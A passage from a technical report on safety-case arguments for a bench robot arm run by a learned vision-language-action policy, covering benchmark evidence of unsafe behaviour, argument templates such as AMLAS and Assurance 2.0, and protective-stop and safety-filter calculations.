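The effect of fine-tuning on π0.5 is a greater concern for the repair company. On one task, fine-tuning on scripted demonstrations left success in the standard scenes at 100% but reduced it at other placements from 93.3% to 34.7%. Fine-tuning on the benchmark's own human demonstrations caused a much smaller loss, 6.6 percentage points on average. The company's 5,000 demonstrations may therefore have made its policy more sensitive to placement than the one it licensed, and trials that start with every bin in its usual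 place would not reveal this.

### Misapplied instructions and wrong objects

Fei and colleagues found that rewording the instruction did comparatively little harm, but their other tests suggest that the policies may have been ignoring it. On one suite, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded about as often with a blank instruction as with the real one. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to go for the original object.

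Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) report similar behaviour in *LIBERO-PRO*. When they replaced a bottle of salad dressing with a tin of soup and told the arm to pick up the dressing, it grasped the soup. When they removed the bottle, the arm grasped at the air where the bottle normally stood. The arm moved in nearly the same way when they replaced the instruction with random letters.

Both teams concluded that the models largely ignore language. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) reached a different view in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, after correcting a fault in how *LIBERO-PRO* delivers instructions. In 381 trials where they had changed the scene or the instruction given to π0.5, the arm repeated the original task in 52%, carried out some other task from its training in 15%, and followed the new requirement, at least approximately, in only 27%. The instruction does affect what the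 arm does, but often by selecting a familiar movement, which the policy then adjusts to what the cameras show.

A robot that moves smoothly to the wrong object is more worrying for safety than one that flails. In nine trials, the researchers swapped two objects and also shifted them. Each time, the arm smoothly tracked whichever object was now in the familiar slot. If a worker at the packing bench swaps the knife and screwdriver bins, the robot might neatly grasp a knife, and nothing in its motion would warn the person beside it.

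More varied demonstrations help a lot. Chen and colleagues tested policies on a real UR5e arm, each trained on 400 demonstrations. With objects in new positions, the policy trained on a single layout succeeded in 3 of 40 trials, the one trained on four layouts in 30, and the one trained on matched pairs of layouts in 35. The company should therefore record demonstrations of the same instruction with the bins in different places, and make sure the images show which movement is right.

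Stray text in an instruction can also make a policy fail. Users of *LIBERO-Plus* had reported that the benchmark adds technical parameters to its instructions, and these appear in 84.7% of them. When Ide and colleagues removed the parameters, the success rates of two small models rose by 18 to 52 percentage points, depending on the suite, while those of the other eight models changed by at most 8.2 points. The benchmark's results therefore still seem broadly sound for most models. But in a separate test, two irrelevant words cut one model's success rate by 76 points, so the bench's four buttons should send exactly the wording used in training, without an order number or a polite phrase.

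### Delay, jumps and excessive force

Chunking reduces compounding error, but the arm does not react to anything new while it executes a chunk. At 20 actions a second, a chunk of fifty actions takes 2.5 seconds, and even a chunk of ten takes half a second. Safety engineers commonly assume that a hand can move at 2 metres a second, so it could cross the 20-centimetre gap around a blade in a tenth of a second. The company therefore can't rely on the policy to react to a hand in time, however well it was trained.

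Computing the next chunk takes time too. If it takes 200 milliseconds while the arm moves at half a metre a second, the arm will be 10 centimetres from its position in the latest image by the time the new chunk starts. Successive chunks can also be inconsistent. If the arm passes a box on the left in some demonstrations and on the right in others, one chunk may start to the left and the next may switch to the right, which makes the arm jerk or hit the box.

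Executing fewer actions between observations can raise or lower a policy's success rate. Ide and colleagues found that π0.5 succeeded in 85.7% of standard trials when it executed 50 actions between observations and 98.2% when it executed ten. In a different simulator, every configuration they tested did worst at its lowest setting. The number of actions belongs in the safety case's description of the software version, because changing it changes the robot's behaviour even if the weights stay the same.

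Excessive force has a different cause. Most policies output positions, and a low-level controller pushes until the arm reaches them. If a stiff controller adds 10 newtons for each millimetre of error, it will press with 150 newtons on a person's finger that holds the gripper 15 millimetres short of its target. That is slightly above the 140-newton limit that international guidance gives for sustained pressure on a hand. Operators of common teleoperation rigs can't feel these forces and the recordings often omit them, so the policy has little data from which to learn how gently to push. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a robot that picks up a bag of crisps as planned but crushes them, and a robot at the bench could puncture a battery in the same way.

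The published evidence on force is thin, because simulated benchmarks mostly count finished tasks. The author will have to measure it on the robot.

### Falls

Unlike a fixed arm, a legged robot can fall, because it needs constant control to stay balanced. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that for unstable systems in general, no method of learning from expert demonstrations alone can rule out exponential error. Sufficiently varied demonstrations can avoid the problem, but developers usually train balance by reinforcement learning in simulation instead. Arm movements learned from demonstrations can still make the robot lose its balance, for example when it reaches too far with a heavy tool or pulls on a stuck tray.

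If a rigid, uniform body 1.7 metres tall topples from standing, its top hits the floor at √(3 × 9.8 × 1.7) ≈ 7 metres a second, or about 25 kilometres an hour. A real humanoid bends and may try to catch itself, so this is only a rough guide. The benchmarks in this section use robots with fixed bases, so they provide no evidence about falls. If the company bought a humanoid, it would need its own record of falls per working hour, including those that a safety harness caught.

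### Unsafe success

A robot can also do something dangerous while completing its task. *SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens in 97 simulated tasks, each with at least one safe solution. In one, the robot must move a coffee can onto a plate, but a bottle is leaning on the can. A policy that goes straight for the can knocks the bottle over and still gets a full score for the task.

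The tasks cover hazards present at the start, hazards during the movement and hazards left behind. Luo and colleagues tested four policies (π0.5, GR00T N1.7, DreamZero and Cosmos3), none of which had been trained on these tasks. They ran each policy 30 times on each task with each of three kinds of instruction. The results across the four policies with the ordinary instruction were as follows.

| Hazard | Completed | Completed safely | Completed unsafely |
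|---|---|---|---|
| Present at the start | 30.5% | 3.8% | 26.7% |
| During the movement | 34.8% | 17.1% | 17.7% |
| Left behind afterwards | 35.2% | 5.6% | 29.7% |
| All tasks | 33.7% | 9.8% | 23.9% |

71% of the successful trials broke the safety requirement. Cosmos3, the most capable policy, completed 52.2% of its trials, but only 15.1% of all its trials were both complete and safe. GR00T had the lowest rate of hazards left behind, probably in part because it seldom got as far as putting anything down.

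A general request to work safely barely raised the share of safe completions, from 9.8% to 10.1%. A precise warning, such as not to move the can until the bottle was somewhere safe, lowered it to 5.9%. The warning reduced the hazards left behind, but violations during the movement rose from 67.9% to 77.9% of trials. One plausible reason is that the longer instructions were unlike those in training, since a few extra words can badly affect some models. A safety case should not count a prompt instruction as a safeguard unless tests on the actual robot show that it works.

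The 71% comes from tasks that Luo and colleagues designed so that the obvious route was dangerous, so it doesn't estimate how often robots are unsafe in ordinary work. It also counts events that are not injuries, such as a toppled bottle. The simulator leaves out sensor noise and real material damage. The automatic scoring does seem reliable. On 240 videos that people also judged, about 96% of the violations it flagged were real, and it missed about 1%.

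Testers can still apply the test design to the kit-packing robot by setting up all three kinds of hazard. They could lean a bare blade against a spanner, put a dummy hand under the direct path to the tray, and check whether any battery terminal touches metal after the robot has finished. They should report safe completions separately from unsafe ones.

### Semantic hazards

The coffee can is dangerous to move because of where the bottle is. In other cases the movement is fine, and the danger comes from what the objects are. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests this with pairs of tasks that need nearly the same movements, such as handing a baby a toy or a knife. The pairing matters because a clumsy policy can look safe simply by failing at the dangerous task. If the policy can hand over the toy, its failure to hand over the knife is stronger evidence that the policy is safe.

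The researchers fine-tuned four VLAs on safe tasks only. As the models got better at these tasks, they also got better at dangerous versions they had never seen in training. By the end, π0 completed 36% of safe tasks and 33% of dangerous ones in simulation. It reached the point where harm was imminent in 61% of dangerous trials. Nearly half of those trials were not completed because the model executed the task badly, which could be mistaken for restraint.

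π0 also carried out dangerous instructions on a real Franka arm, in tests that used a soft mannequin in place of the baby and harmless substitutes for other hazards. Across five task families, with 100 trials per instruction, it completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the dangerous ones. It handed over the safe object in 89% of trials and the dangerous one in 82%.

Adding examples of refusal to the training data, in which the arm begins the task and then withdraws before doing harm, sharply reduced dangerous completions on the real arm, to 0.4%. Safe completions stayed about the same, at 47.4%. This is encouraging, but the refusals seem to have covered the same kinds of hazard as the tests. In simulation, the remaining failures clustered where the safe and dangerous versions looked or sounded alike.

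A separate vision-language model that could halt the policy also helped. In the tests, it caught every electrical, fire and privacy hazard but no hazards to property, such as throwing away a wallet. It also wrongly flagged a third of the safe scenes in the fire category.

The packing bench's four buttons prevent most dangerous requests, but an ordinary instruction can still become dangerous if a battery has swollen. The company should therefore record demonstrations in which the operator leaves damaged batteries alone, and test with types of damage that the demonstrations did not include.

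### Injuries and incidents in service

Little public evidence exists about injuries from robots with learned policies, because few of them have worked beside people for long and injury reports seldom say what kind of software controlled the machine. Sanders, Şener and Chen searched US severe-injury reports from 2015 to 2022 and found 77 robot accidents. The accidents with fixed robots mostly caused amputated fingers and broken bones. Most of the robots were conventional, but a robot running a learned policy can trap a finger in the same places.

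A learned controller can move a robot dangerously when the robot is in a state outside the controller's training. In a widely shared video from 2025, a Unitree H1 humanoid belonging to REK, a robot-fighting company, thrashed violently while it hung from a frame, and people had to keep clear. The company's head said the team had started a whole-body policy while the robot's feet were off the ground. A hazard log for a humanoid should cover starting, lifting and repairing the robot, as well as its normal work.

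The most serious claims come from a lawsuit that Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the humanoid maker Figure, filed against the company in November 2025 over his dismissal. He alleges that he warned managers that the robots could fracture a human skull, and that one malfunctioned and cut a gash about 6 millimetres deep in a steel refrigerator door. Figure denies the allegations and says it dismissed him for poor performance. A safety engineer can reasonably test for the alleged malfunction, but can't use it to estimate how often such malfunctions happen.

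## Kinds of safety argument and what each needs

Once the company has a hazard log for the packing bench, it must argue that the risk from each entry is tolerable. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, sort such arguments by their style of reasoning, such as comparative, causal or risk-based. For a robot, it is more useful to sort them by what stands between the policy and an injury:

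- **Harm limit:** the robot can't do serious harm, whatever the policy commands.
- **Training:** the data and the training process were good enough to produce safe behaviour.
- **Measurement:** tests show that the policy behaves dangerously rarely enough.
- **Detection:** a monitor or a person catches failures in time.
- **Comparison:** the robot is no more dangerous than the arrangement it replaces.

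### Limiting the harm

A moving blade can cut a worker only if it reaches a hand. A conventional stop circuit halts the arm before that happens, whatever the policy commands, so the policy can't cut anyone with a moving blade. This argument needs no evidence about the policy's training or usual behaviour, which makes it attractive when nobody can inspect the policy.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, describe how engineers often deal with a poorly understood component by adding a "guard", a separate component that checks the system as it runs and that they can assure strongly. They complain that AI developers mostly adjust the model instead, which they compare to "the fox guarding the henhouse". *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of learned driving systems, reports that the public evidence for their safety is mostly benchmark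 scores, and predicts that practical systems will need something that constrains or monitors the learned planner.

The argument depends on the circuit limiting whatever does the harm. Limits on speed, force and distance work well against being struck or crushed. They don't help if a battery terminal ends up resting against a spanner, because the policy can put it there slowly and gently. A cloned policy may also handle objects in ways the engineers never tested. If it grips a knife by the end of the handle, the blade sticks out further than it did in the stopping-distance measurements. Even a stationary blade can cut a worker who pulls a hand back too quickly.

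### Trusting the training

The training argument is that the operators packed safely in conditions like those at the bench, and training made the policy do what they did, so the policy will pack safely too.

Some researchers define safety in almost these terms. *TAIL-Safe* (2026) describes a basic safety assurance as confidence that a robot will carry out its task the way it learned it from demonstrations. *To Do or Not to Do* (2026) notes that there is no general consensus on what makes a policy learned this way safe, and proposes guaranteeing that the policy achieves its maximum possible task success from within a certain region of states. These definitions save people from writing a requirement for each task. But they tie safety to task success, and a robot can succeed at its task and still create a hazard, for example by knocking a blade off the bench before completing a kit.

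Compounding error is one reason to doubt this argument. Another is that a policy may respond to something that merely accompanies the expert's reason for acting, as *SAFER* (2026), a paper on driving, mentions. Suppose the operators paused whenever a worker refilled a bin, and the worker always lifted the bin's lid first. The policy might learn to pause for raised lids, and would then keep moving when somebody reached in to straighten a kit without lifting a lid.

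Checking the policy against demonstrations held back from training would not reveal this, because the lid goes up in those recordings too. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) calls low error on such data "necessary but not sufficient evidence of driving ability", and the same applies to packing.

The training argument is therefore too weak to support a claim about injuries on its own, but it can support other arguments. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, separates risk arguments, which deal with the causes of hazards, from confidence arguments, which give reasons to believe the risk arguments. Training records belong mainly in confidence arguments. If they show that operators packed with the bins in many different places, there is more reason to believe that good trial results will still hold if the layout changes. A serious flaw in the records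 should count heavily against the case, even though good records add only modest support.

### Measuring the behaviour

In the measurement argument, testers run the policy in conditions meant to represent its work and count the dangerous events. If there are few enough, they infer that the rate in service will be below the limit. The inference depends on whether the conditions were representative and whether the testers counted the right events.

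*SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) adds to the evidence that task completion is the wrong measure of safety. It rescored existing simulated benchmarks for excessive contact, disturbed bystander objects, unstable grasps and self-collisions. Fifteen policies completed more than 90% of their tabletop tasks, yet 18% to 28% of their trials were unsafe. In kitchen tasks, 38% to 56% of successful trials broke at least one safety condition. Most of these violations are much less serious than injuries.

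For a cloned policy, the most likely defeater is a difference between the trials and the workplace, such as a nudged camera or a swapped bin. A few hundred trials also can't measure a rate as low as the bench's limit, which is one breach of the 20-centimetre rule in 300,000 kits.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) objects more generally to arguing that an AI system is safe because its developer found no problems before release. It argues that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout development, and that testing is only one part of the case. The criticism is fair, but nobody designed the movements of a cloned policy, so there are fewer design decisions to cite. The best ones available concern the bench, such as buying sheathed blades and replacing free-form instructions with four buttons.

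### Catching failures in time

The detection argument holds only if a failure gives some sign before it does harm, a monitor or a person notices the sign and intervenes, and the intervention leaves everyone safe. Most of the difficulty is timing. A hand can cross the gap around a blade in a tenth of a second, so a monitor that checks an image twice a second can't prevent the cut, though the same monitor has plenty of time to find a badly packed blade in a finished kit.

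Cloned policies are hard to monitor because a robot can do the wrong thing while moving normally. *TAIL-Safe* uses the training data to learn a score for each possible action, based on how well the task is likely to go, and steers the arm towards higher-scoring actions when it gets into trouble. This might well catch a gripper drifting off course, but could easily miss the arm neatly picking up a knife from a bin that used to hold screwdrivers. A monitor trained on the same demonstrations as the policy may also fail in the same situations.

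Where detection does work, it makes measurement much easier. Suppose that at most one kit in 300,000 may reach the worker with a badly packed blade. If an inspection catches 99% of the bad kits, the policy may produce

(1/300,000) / (1 − 0.99) = 1 bad kit in 3,000,

and the company can realistically test for that. The 99% has to come from bad kits that this policy produces, however. An inspection camera might find almost every blade that testers misplace by hand and miss the ones the robot leaves underneath a battery.

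### Comparing the robot with hand packing

If people already pack these kits at a tolerable rate of injury, and the robot injures people no more often, then the robot's rate is tolerable too. Safety engineers accept this kind of reasoning. AMLAS, a University of York method for assuring machine learning, includes existing systems among the sources for deciding how much risk to accept (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, 2021).

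The weak premise is that the old arrangement was acceptable and that its danger is known. Lee and colleagues point out that developers often compare AI with people or systems that were never formally certified. Even the injury rate may be uncertain. If hand-packing causes one injury per 100 bench-years, a depot with five benches would expect to record only one injury in 20 years.

The robot didn't learn everything that made its demonstrators careful, so the comparison with hand packing is weaker than it may seem. A person who has never seen a swollen battery may still put it aside, while the policy may pack it. The robot also endangers people nearby, whereas someone packing by hand mostly risks cutting their own fingers. The company can use hand packing to judge whether its overall target is reasonable, but it shouldn't excuse a preventable hazard because the old job was dangerous too.

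### Putting a cloned policy through AMLAS

AMLAS covers the part of a safety case that concerns a machine-learning component. It has six stages: defining the scope, writing safety requirements for the model, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. At the end of each stage, the author fills in an argument pattern drawn in goal structuring notation.

The first stage allocates some of the whole system's safety requirements to the learned component. In one of Hawkins and colleagues' examples, a car must identify pedestrians at a crossing from 50 metres away. The second stage turns this into a requirement on the model's output, for example that the box it draws round a pedestrian is at most 10% larger than necessary. The data requirements follow from the model's requirements, which the verification stage tests the model against.

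With a cloned policy, the first stage may have no written requirement to start from, because nobody specified how the arm should behave near a hand. If the author treats the demonstrations as the requirements, every later stage would appear to succeed. The data would meet the requirements by definition, and the policy would pass verification by imitating further demonstrations. The safety case could then be completed without any requirement for how the arm behaves near a hand.

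Hawkins and colleagues note that people often see requirements as "implicitly encoded in the data". They consider this a significant difficulty for rare events such as accidents, and still expect developers to work from concrete safety requirements. The company therefore has to use the requirements from its hazard analysis. It can assign the 20-centimetre rule to the stop circuit, since AMLAS allows conventional components to reduce the burden on the learned one. The policy would still have to meet requirements such as laying every blade edge down. The company can then specify what the demonstrations must contain, including blades that arrive the wrong way round.

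AMLAS also explicitly assumes that the allocated requirements are correct, and leaves the justification to the wider safety case. This assumption is risky. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure to verify software against its safety requirements. The accidents they describe happened because the requirements didn't adequately address the hazards, as with the Boeing 737 MAX, where nobody dealt properly with the failure of a single sensor. Pretraining adds another problem, because AMLAS requires developers who reuse data to explain why it suits the new setting, and the repair company can't do this for data it has never seen.

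### Whole-system and instruction-based templates

The BIG argument, also from York, starts from the whole system. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded". A balanced case covers safety alongside other ethical issues, such as privacy and fairness. An integrated case connects the social, ethical and technical parts. A grounded case follows established safety practice, with effort in proportion to risk.

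At the bench, this approach would make the company ask who bears the risk and whether the robot's cameras should film two workers all day. It fits a general-purpose policy better than AMLAS does, because it covers general-purpose models as well as narrow ones. But it is mainly useful for the upper levels of the safety case, so the case's author still has to find an argument that the blade won't reach the hand.

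*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a template for a robot that takes instructions. Its method, RAISE, starts with the hazard analysis that carmakers use. For SimLingo, a driving model that accepts instructions in ordinary language, Yu and colleagues listed five functions and nine driving situations, such as overtaking and reversing. They then worked out what a dangerous instruction could cause in each situation and, unusually, what should happen after a safe one.

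A safety case can use the "reject instruction" pattern to argue, situation by situation, that the car refuses dangerous instructions, and the "accept adequate instructions" pattern to argue that it carries out safe ones. Using both is sensible because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first pattern.

The evidence is much less developed than the structure. RAISE involves searching the system's existing documents for support for each lowest-level claim, and Yu and colleagues report no new trials of whether SimLingo refuses dangerous instructions. The top claim, that SimLingo is "sufficiently safe", applies to driving in the CARLA simulator. One reason given for accepting safe instructions is also tied to the simulator, where a car collects penalty points if it fails to accept them. Yu and colleagues leave ambiguous and adversarial instructions to future work.

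The pairing of the two patterns transfers well to the bench, where the company could claim that the robot leaves swollen batteries alone and that it packs sound ones, and test both. The breakdown into situations transfers less well. A car mostly has to avoid touching things, while a packing robot has to touch them with the right force. Driving also has a fairly short list of manoeuvres, and the instruction itself often makes a manoeuvre dangerous. At the bench, the same button press is safe or dangerous depending on what is in the bin, so the company also has to break the argument down by the condition of the objects.

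### Confirmation bias and the case against the robot

An author who sets out to show that a robot is safe tends to notice evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, is the best-known critic of safety cases on these grounds, in work including *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). In a post to the System Safety mailing list, she added that reviewers have the same bias and argued that prescriptive rules based on past experience would work better. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases, consider the risk of confirmation bias a credible criticism.

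Rules based on experience suit stop circuits, because engineers have plenty of experience with them. Cloned policies have had few accidents to learn from, so someone has to reason about the particular robot. The practical problem is making that reasoning less one-sided.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, propose requiring safety case authors to look for defeaters as systematically as engineers look for hazards. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as a trial in which the blade came within 12 centimetres of the dummy hand. An undercutting defeater undermines the evidence for a claim without showing that the claim is false, such as the discovery that an engineer measured the stopping distance with an empty gripper. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest writing a "countercase", which argues that the top claim is false.

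Under their approach, evidence must distinguish a claim from its opposite. If c is the claim and e the evidence, one measure of its weight is

[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)].

Suppose the claim is that the policy still picks the right tools after somebody moves the bins, and the evidence is 100 trials without a wrong pick. If the bins stayed in place during the trials, a policy that fails when they move might still have a 95% chance of passing, compared with 99% for a good policy. The weight is then 0.04/1.94, or about 0.02. If the testers moved the bins and the bad policy's chance of passing fell to 10%, the weight would be 0.89/1.09, or about 0.82. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly recommend rough judgements over invented probabilities, but even a rough judgement would show that the trials with the bins in place gave almost no support for this claim.

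They also want each step of reasoning to be as close to a proof as possible. An argument that deals with every hazard on a list therefore also needs a claim that the list is complete. Nobody can fully establish that a list of semantic hazards is complete, so the author has to say so.

Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, explain how to record the doubts. Until someone investigates a doubt, the claim it concerns counts as unsupported, as does every claim that depends on it, up to the top of the case. If the doubt proves justified, the author must change the case, and perhaps the robot, or explicitly accept the residual risk if it is small enough. If the doubt proves unfounded, the reasoning stays on file for later reviewers who have the same doubt.

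This answers Leveson well but incompletely, because a biased author can fill the file with doubts that are easy to dismiss. In Hawkins's method, the author looks for challenges after each step of the argument, while the design can still change, and there is also an independent review. The company could also pay an outsider to write the countercase before the trials start and let that person choose some of the tests.

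### Which argument suits which hazard

| Hazard | Argument that can carry the claim | What can support it |
|---|---|---|
| A moving arm or blade hits someone | Harm limit, through a protective stop | Measurement of how close the blade comes to a dummy hand |
| The gripper traps fingers | Harm limit, through a cap on force | Measurement with a force sensor |
| A tool falls on someone | Harm limit if a raised edge or screen can catch it, otherwise measurement | Training on demonstrations that release tools low over the tray |
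| A battery catches fire after packing | Detection, by inspecting kits before anyone stacks them | A limit on grip force, which prevents crushing but not short circuits |
| A badly packed blade cuts the worker closing the kit | Detection and measurement together | Training on blades that arrive in different positions |
| The robot packs a damaged or unlisted object | Measurement with planted objects, together with detection | Training on demonstrations that leave such objects alone |
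| A humanoid falls on someone | Harm limit, by keeping people out of its falling range | Measurement of falls per working hour |
| Minor injuries add up over the whole job | Measurement, with comparison to judge the target | Injury records from hand packing |

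## Limiting harm whatever the policy commands

In the harm-limit argument, the author assumes that the policy might command any motion the arm can make, at the worst possible moment. In *AI robots can go rogue*, Barez calls for protection that works even when the AI is wrong, such as zones around people that a robot's arms can't enter and a physical emergency brake. The argument fails if the policy can switch the protection off or change its settings. At the packing bench, the stop circuit therefore has its own sensors and controller, and neither the VLA nor the reasoning model can send it commands.

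### Safety-rated functions

A safety-rated function is a protective function that engineers have designed and certified to a stated rate of dangerous failure. The simplest one for a shared workspace is a monitored stop. When somebody enters the arm's area, the arm halts and stays still, with its motors powered, until they leave. A safety controller monitors the joints and cuts the power if one moves during the stop. Mitsubishi Electric, which makes industrial robots, lists the monitored stop among the functions that ISO 10218-2 requires only in certain applications.

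Speed and separation monitoring lets the arm keep working while people are nearby. Sensors measure the distance to the nearest person, and the controller slows the arm as the gap closes, so it can always stop before contact.

Power and force limiting allows contact but caps how hard the robot can strike or press. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains that ISO 10218-2 distinguishes a body part the robot clamps from one it only pushes aside. The standard's force limits matter mostly for broad contact, and its pressure limits for sharp edges. A blade will exceed the pressure limits at almost any useful force. If a knife presses on a hand with 10 newtons along an edge 20 millimetres long and 0.01 millimetres thick, the pressure is 50 newtons per square millimetre, while the limits for a hand are around 2 or 3. Force limiting can therefore protect fingers from the gripper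 but not from the knife, so the bench also needs a stop.

### How often the protection fails

ISO 13849-1, the main standard for safety-related control systems, grades these functions by performance level, from a (the least reliable) to e. The guide to the standard by IFA (2017), the research institute of Germany's accident insurers, gives the range of dangerous failures per hour for each level. A dangerous failure would stop the function from working when needed. The last column converts the highest permitted rate into robot-years of 2,000 hours.

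| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Robot-years per failure, at worst |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 5 |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 50 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | about 170 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 500 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 5,000 |

According to IBF Solutions, ISO 10218-2 now gives each function a default level. The default is d for a protective stop and for the function that holds the arm to a reduced speed of at most 250 millimetres a second, and c for the emergency stop. Designers can choose another level if they carry out a more thorough risk assessment.

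Level d might not be good enough for the bench. The injury target allows moving blades one injury in 500 robot-years, and a stop that only just meets level d could fail dangerously that often. Workers reach in many times a day, so an unnoticed failure could lead to a cut fairly soon. The author should therefore ask the supplier for the calculated failure rate as well as the level. *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, by the robot controller maker KEBA, mentions one option in the revised standard that requires a rate below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. That is at most one failure in about 1,130 robot-years, less than half the rate allowed for blade injuries.

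These rates describe random hardware faults. IFA warns that even an excellent figure is worthless if somebody has overlooked a fundamental aspect of the design. For example, a highly reliable scanner gives no protection where a worker can reach over its beam. This is a systematic failure, meaning one that recurs until somebody changes the design or how people use the machine. Most failures of a cloned policy are also systematic. If swapping two bins makes the robot pick up a knife, it will probably do so every time. Nobody can predict that from component lifetimes, so it makes no sense to give the policy itself a performance level.

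### Where to trigger the stop

A stop has to trigger early enough for the arm to halt before a person reaches it. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the current edition of ISO 13855, calls the minimum distance between the trigger point and the hazard the separation distance. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the formula as

S = (K × T) + D + Z.

K is the person's approach speed, which is 1,600 millimetres a second for someone walking and 2,000 for a reaching arm. T is the time from detection until the danger has ceased. D, which older editions called the intrusion distance, is how far a hand or arm can get past the sensor before triggering it. Z allows for measurement errors and similar factors.

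DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), from the German accident insurers' association, applies the formula to a robot with a 3D camera system above it. The robot takes 0.3 seconds to stop. The cameras reliably detect objects at least 55 millimetres across, which is enough for an upper arm but not for a hand, so a forearm could reach 388 millimetres into the zone before they respond. The calculation adds 50 millimetres for errors in locating the person and 55 because an object may have to be completely inside the zone before the cameras detect it:

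S = (1,600 × 0.3) + 388 + (50 + 55) = 973 mm.

If the cameras could detect only objects of 70 millimetres or more, an entire outstretched arm might enter before they detected it, and the distance would rise to 1,450 millimetres. Stopping the robot a tenth of a second sooner would shorten the distance by only 160 millimetres.

The workers at the packing bench stand too close for either distance, so a light curtain (a row of parallel light beams) would suit them better. If the beams are close enough together to detect a finger, D is zero, and Z can also be zero because the curtain doesn't move. At the speed of a reaching arm, the same stopping time gives 2,000 × 0.3 = 600 millimetres. Pilz explains that when the result is over 500, engineers may recalculate it at walking speed but may not go below 500. The result at walking speed is 480, so S is 500 millimetres. The 20-centimetre rule adds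 another 200, so the curtain has to be 700 millimetres from the furthest point a blade can reach when the gripper holds the longest knife by the end of its handle.

The arm will stop whenever somebody reaches through the curtain. In DGUV's studies, some operators kept well clear of a detection zone, while others were willing to trigger it if they lost little output. DGUV also warns in its guidance that badly designed zones encourage people to bypass them. The company should therefore let workers refill the bins from outside the curtain, perhaps through chutes.

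ISO 13855 does not cover people who run, jump or fall, or objects that a machine throws. A worker who trips and falls towards the bench at 3 metres a second travels 900 millimetres before the arm stops. Unless a rail is added, the safety case has to state explicitly that this risk is accepted.

### Filters that correct the policy's actions

A protective stop also interrupts harmless work. A safety filter is software that alters or blocks a policy's action if the action would break a stated constraint, usually changing it as little as possible. Many filters use a control barrier function, h(x), which measures the margin left before the constraint is broken when the robot and its surroundings are in state x. It is positive while the constraint holds and negative once the robot has broken it. At the bench, h could be the distance from the blade to the nearest hand, minus the required 0.2 metres.

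The filter permits an action a only if

ḣ(x, a) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0,

where ḣ is the rate at which the margin would change under that action, and α is an increasing function that is zero when the margin is zero. The simplest choice is α(h) = γh, where γ is called the gain. Suppose the gain is 2 per second and the blade is 0.3 metres from a stationary hand, which leaves 0.1 metres to spare. The condition becomes

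ḣ ≥ −2 × 0.1 = −0.2 m/s,

so the blade can approach at no more than 0.2 metres a second. With 0.05 metres to spare, the cap is 0.1 metres a second, and with nothing to spare the blade can't approach at all. The margin never shrinks faster than h(0)e⁻²ᵗ, which never reaches zero, so a blade that starts outside the 20-centimetre limit stays outside it.

If the policy's action breaks the condition, the filter looks for the nearest one that doesn't. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, write this as an optimisation over alternative actions a′:

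minimise ½‖a′ − a‖² subject to ∇h(x) · [f(x) + g(x)a′] + α(h(x)) ≥ 0.

Here f(x) describes how the state would change without a command, and g(x) describes the effect of a command. The constraint is linear in a′, so a computer can solve the problem at every control step. If the policy commands 0.5 metres a second towards the hand and 0.3 sideways, the filter reduces the speed towards the hand to 0.2 and leaves the sideways speed unchanged.

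The guarantee holds only if the arm can carry out at least one permitted action. If a hand moves towards the blade at 2 metres a second with 0.1 metres to spare, the arm would have to retreat at 1.8 metres a second, starting immediately. No arm can do that, so the bench still needs its stop.

The filter also needs an accurate estimate of where the hand is. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, a vision model found the obstacle in a camera image, and software fitted an ellipsoid around it using depth measurements. If such a system estimates that a hand is 10 centimetres further away than it is, it will let the robot approach at 0.2 metres a second when the true margin is zero. If it misses the hand, it applies no constraint. A proof about the filter would still be valid in both cases, so it cannot by itself show that the robot is safe. The experiments also fitted an ellipsoid only to the end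 of the robot's arm, so the filter as tested would not stop the robot's elbow from hitting someone.

### How corrections can make the policy fail

A correction can move the arm somewhere the demonstrations didn't cover. Huang and colleagues tested this on a real Franka arm with two tasks, putting a sponge in a basket and closing a drawer. An obstacle blocked the direct route in every trial. They compared policies trained on ordinary demonstrations with policies trained on the same number of more varied ones. Each entry in the table is the share of 20 trials that the robot completed without a collision.

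| Policy and task | Ordinary demonstrations, no filter | Ordinary demonstrations, filter | Varied routes, filter | Routes around obstacles, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, sponge | 0% | 5% | 65% | 75% |
| π0.5, drawer | 0% | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| GR00T N1.5, sponge | 0% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| GR00T N1.5, drawer | 0% | 40% | 70% | 90% |

The filter prevented every collision, but it often kept the policy from finishing the task. Without the filter, π0.5 closed the drawer in 45% of trials, hitting the obstacle each time. With it, π0.5 closed the drawer in only 5%.

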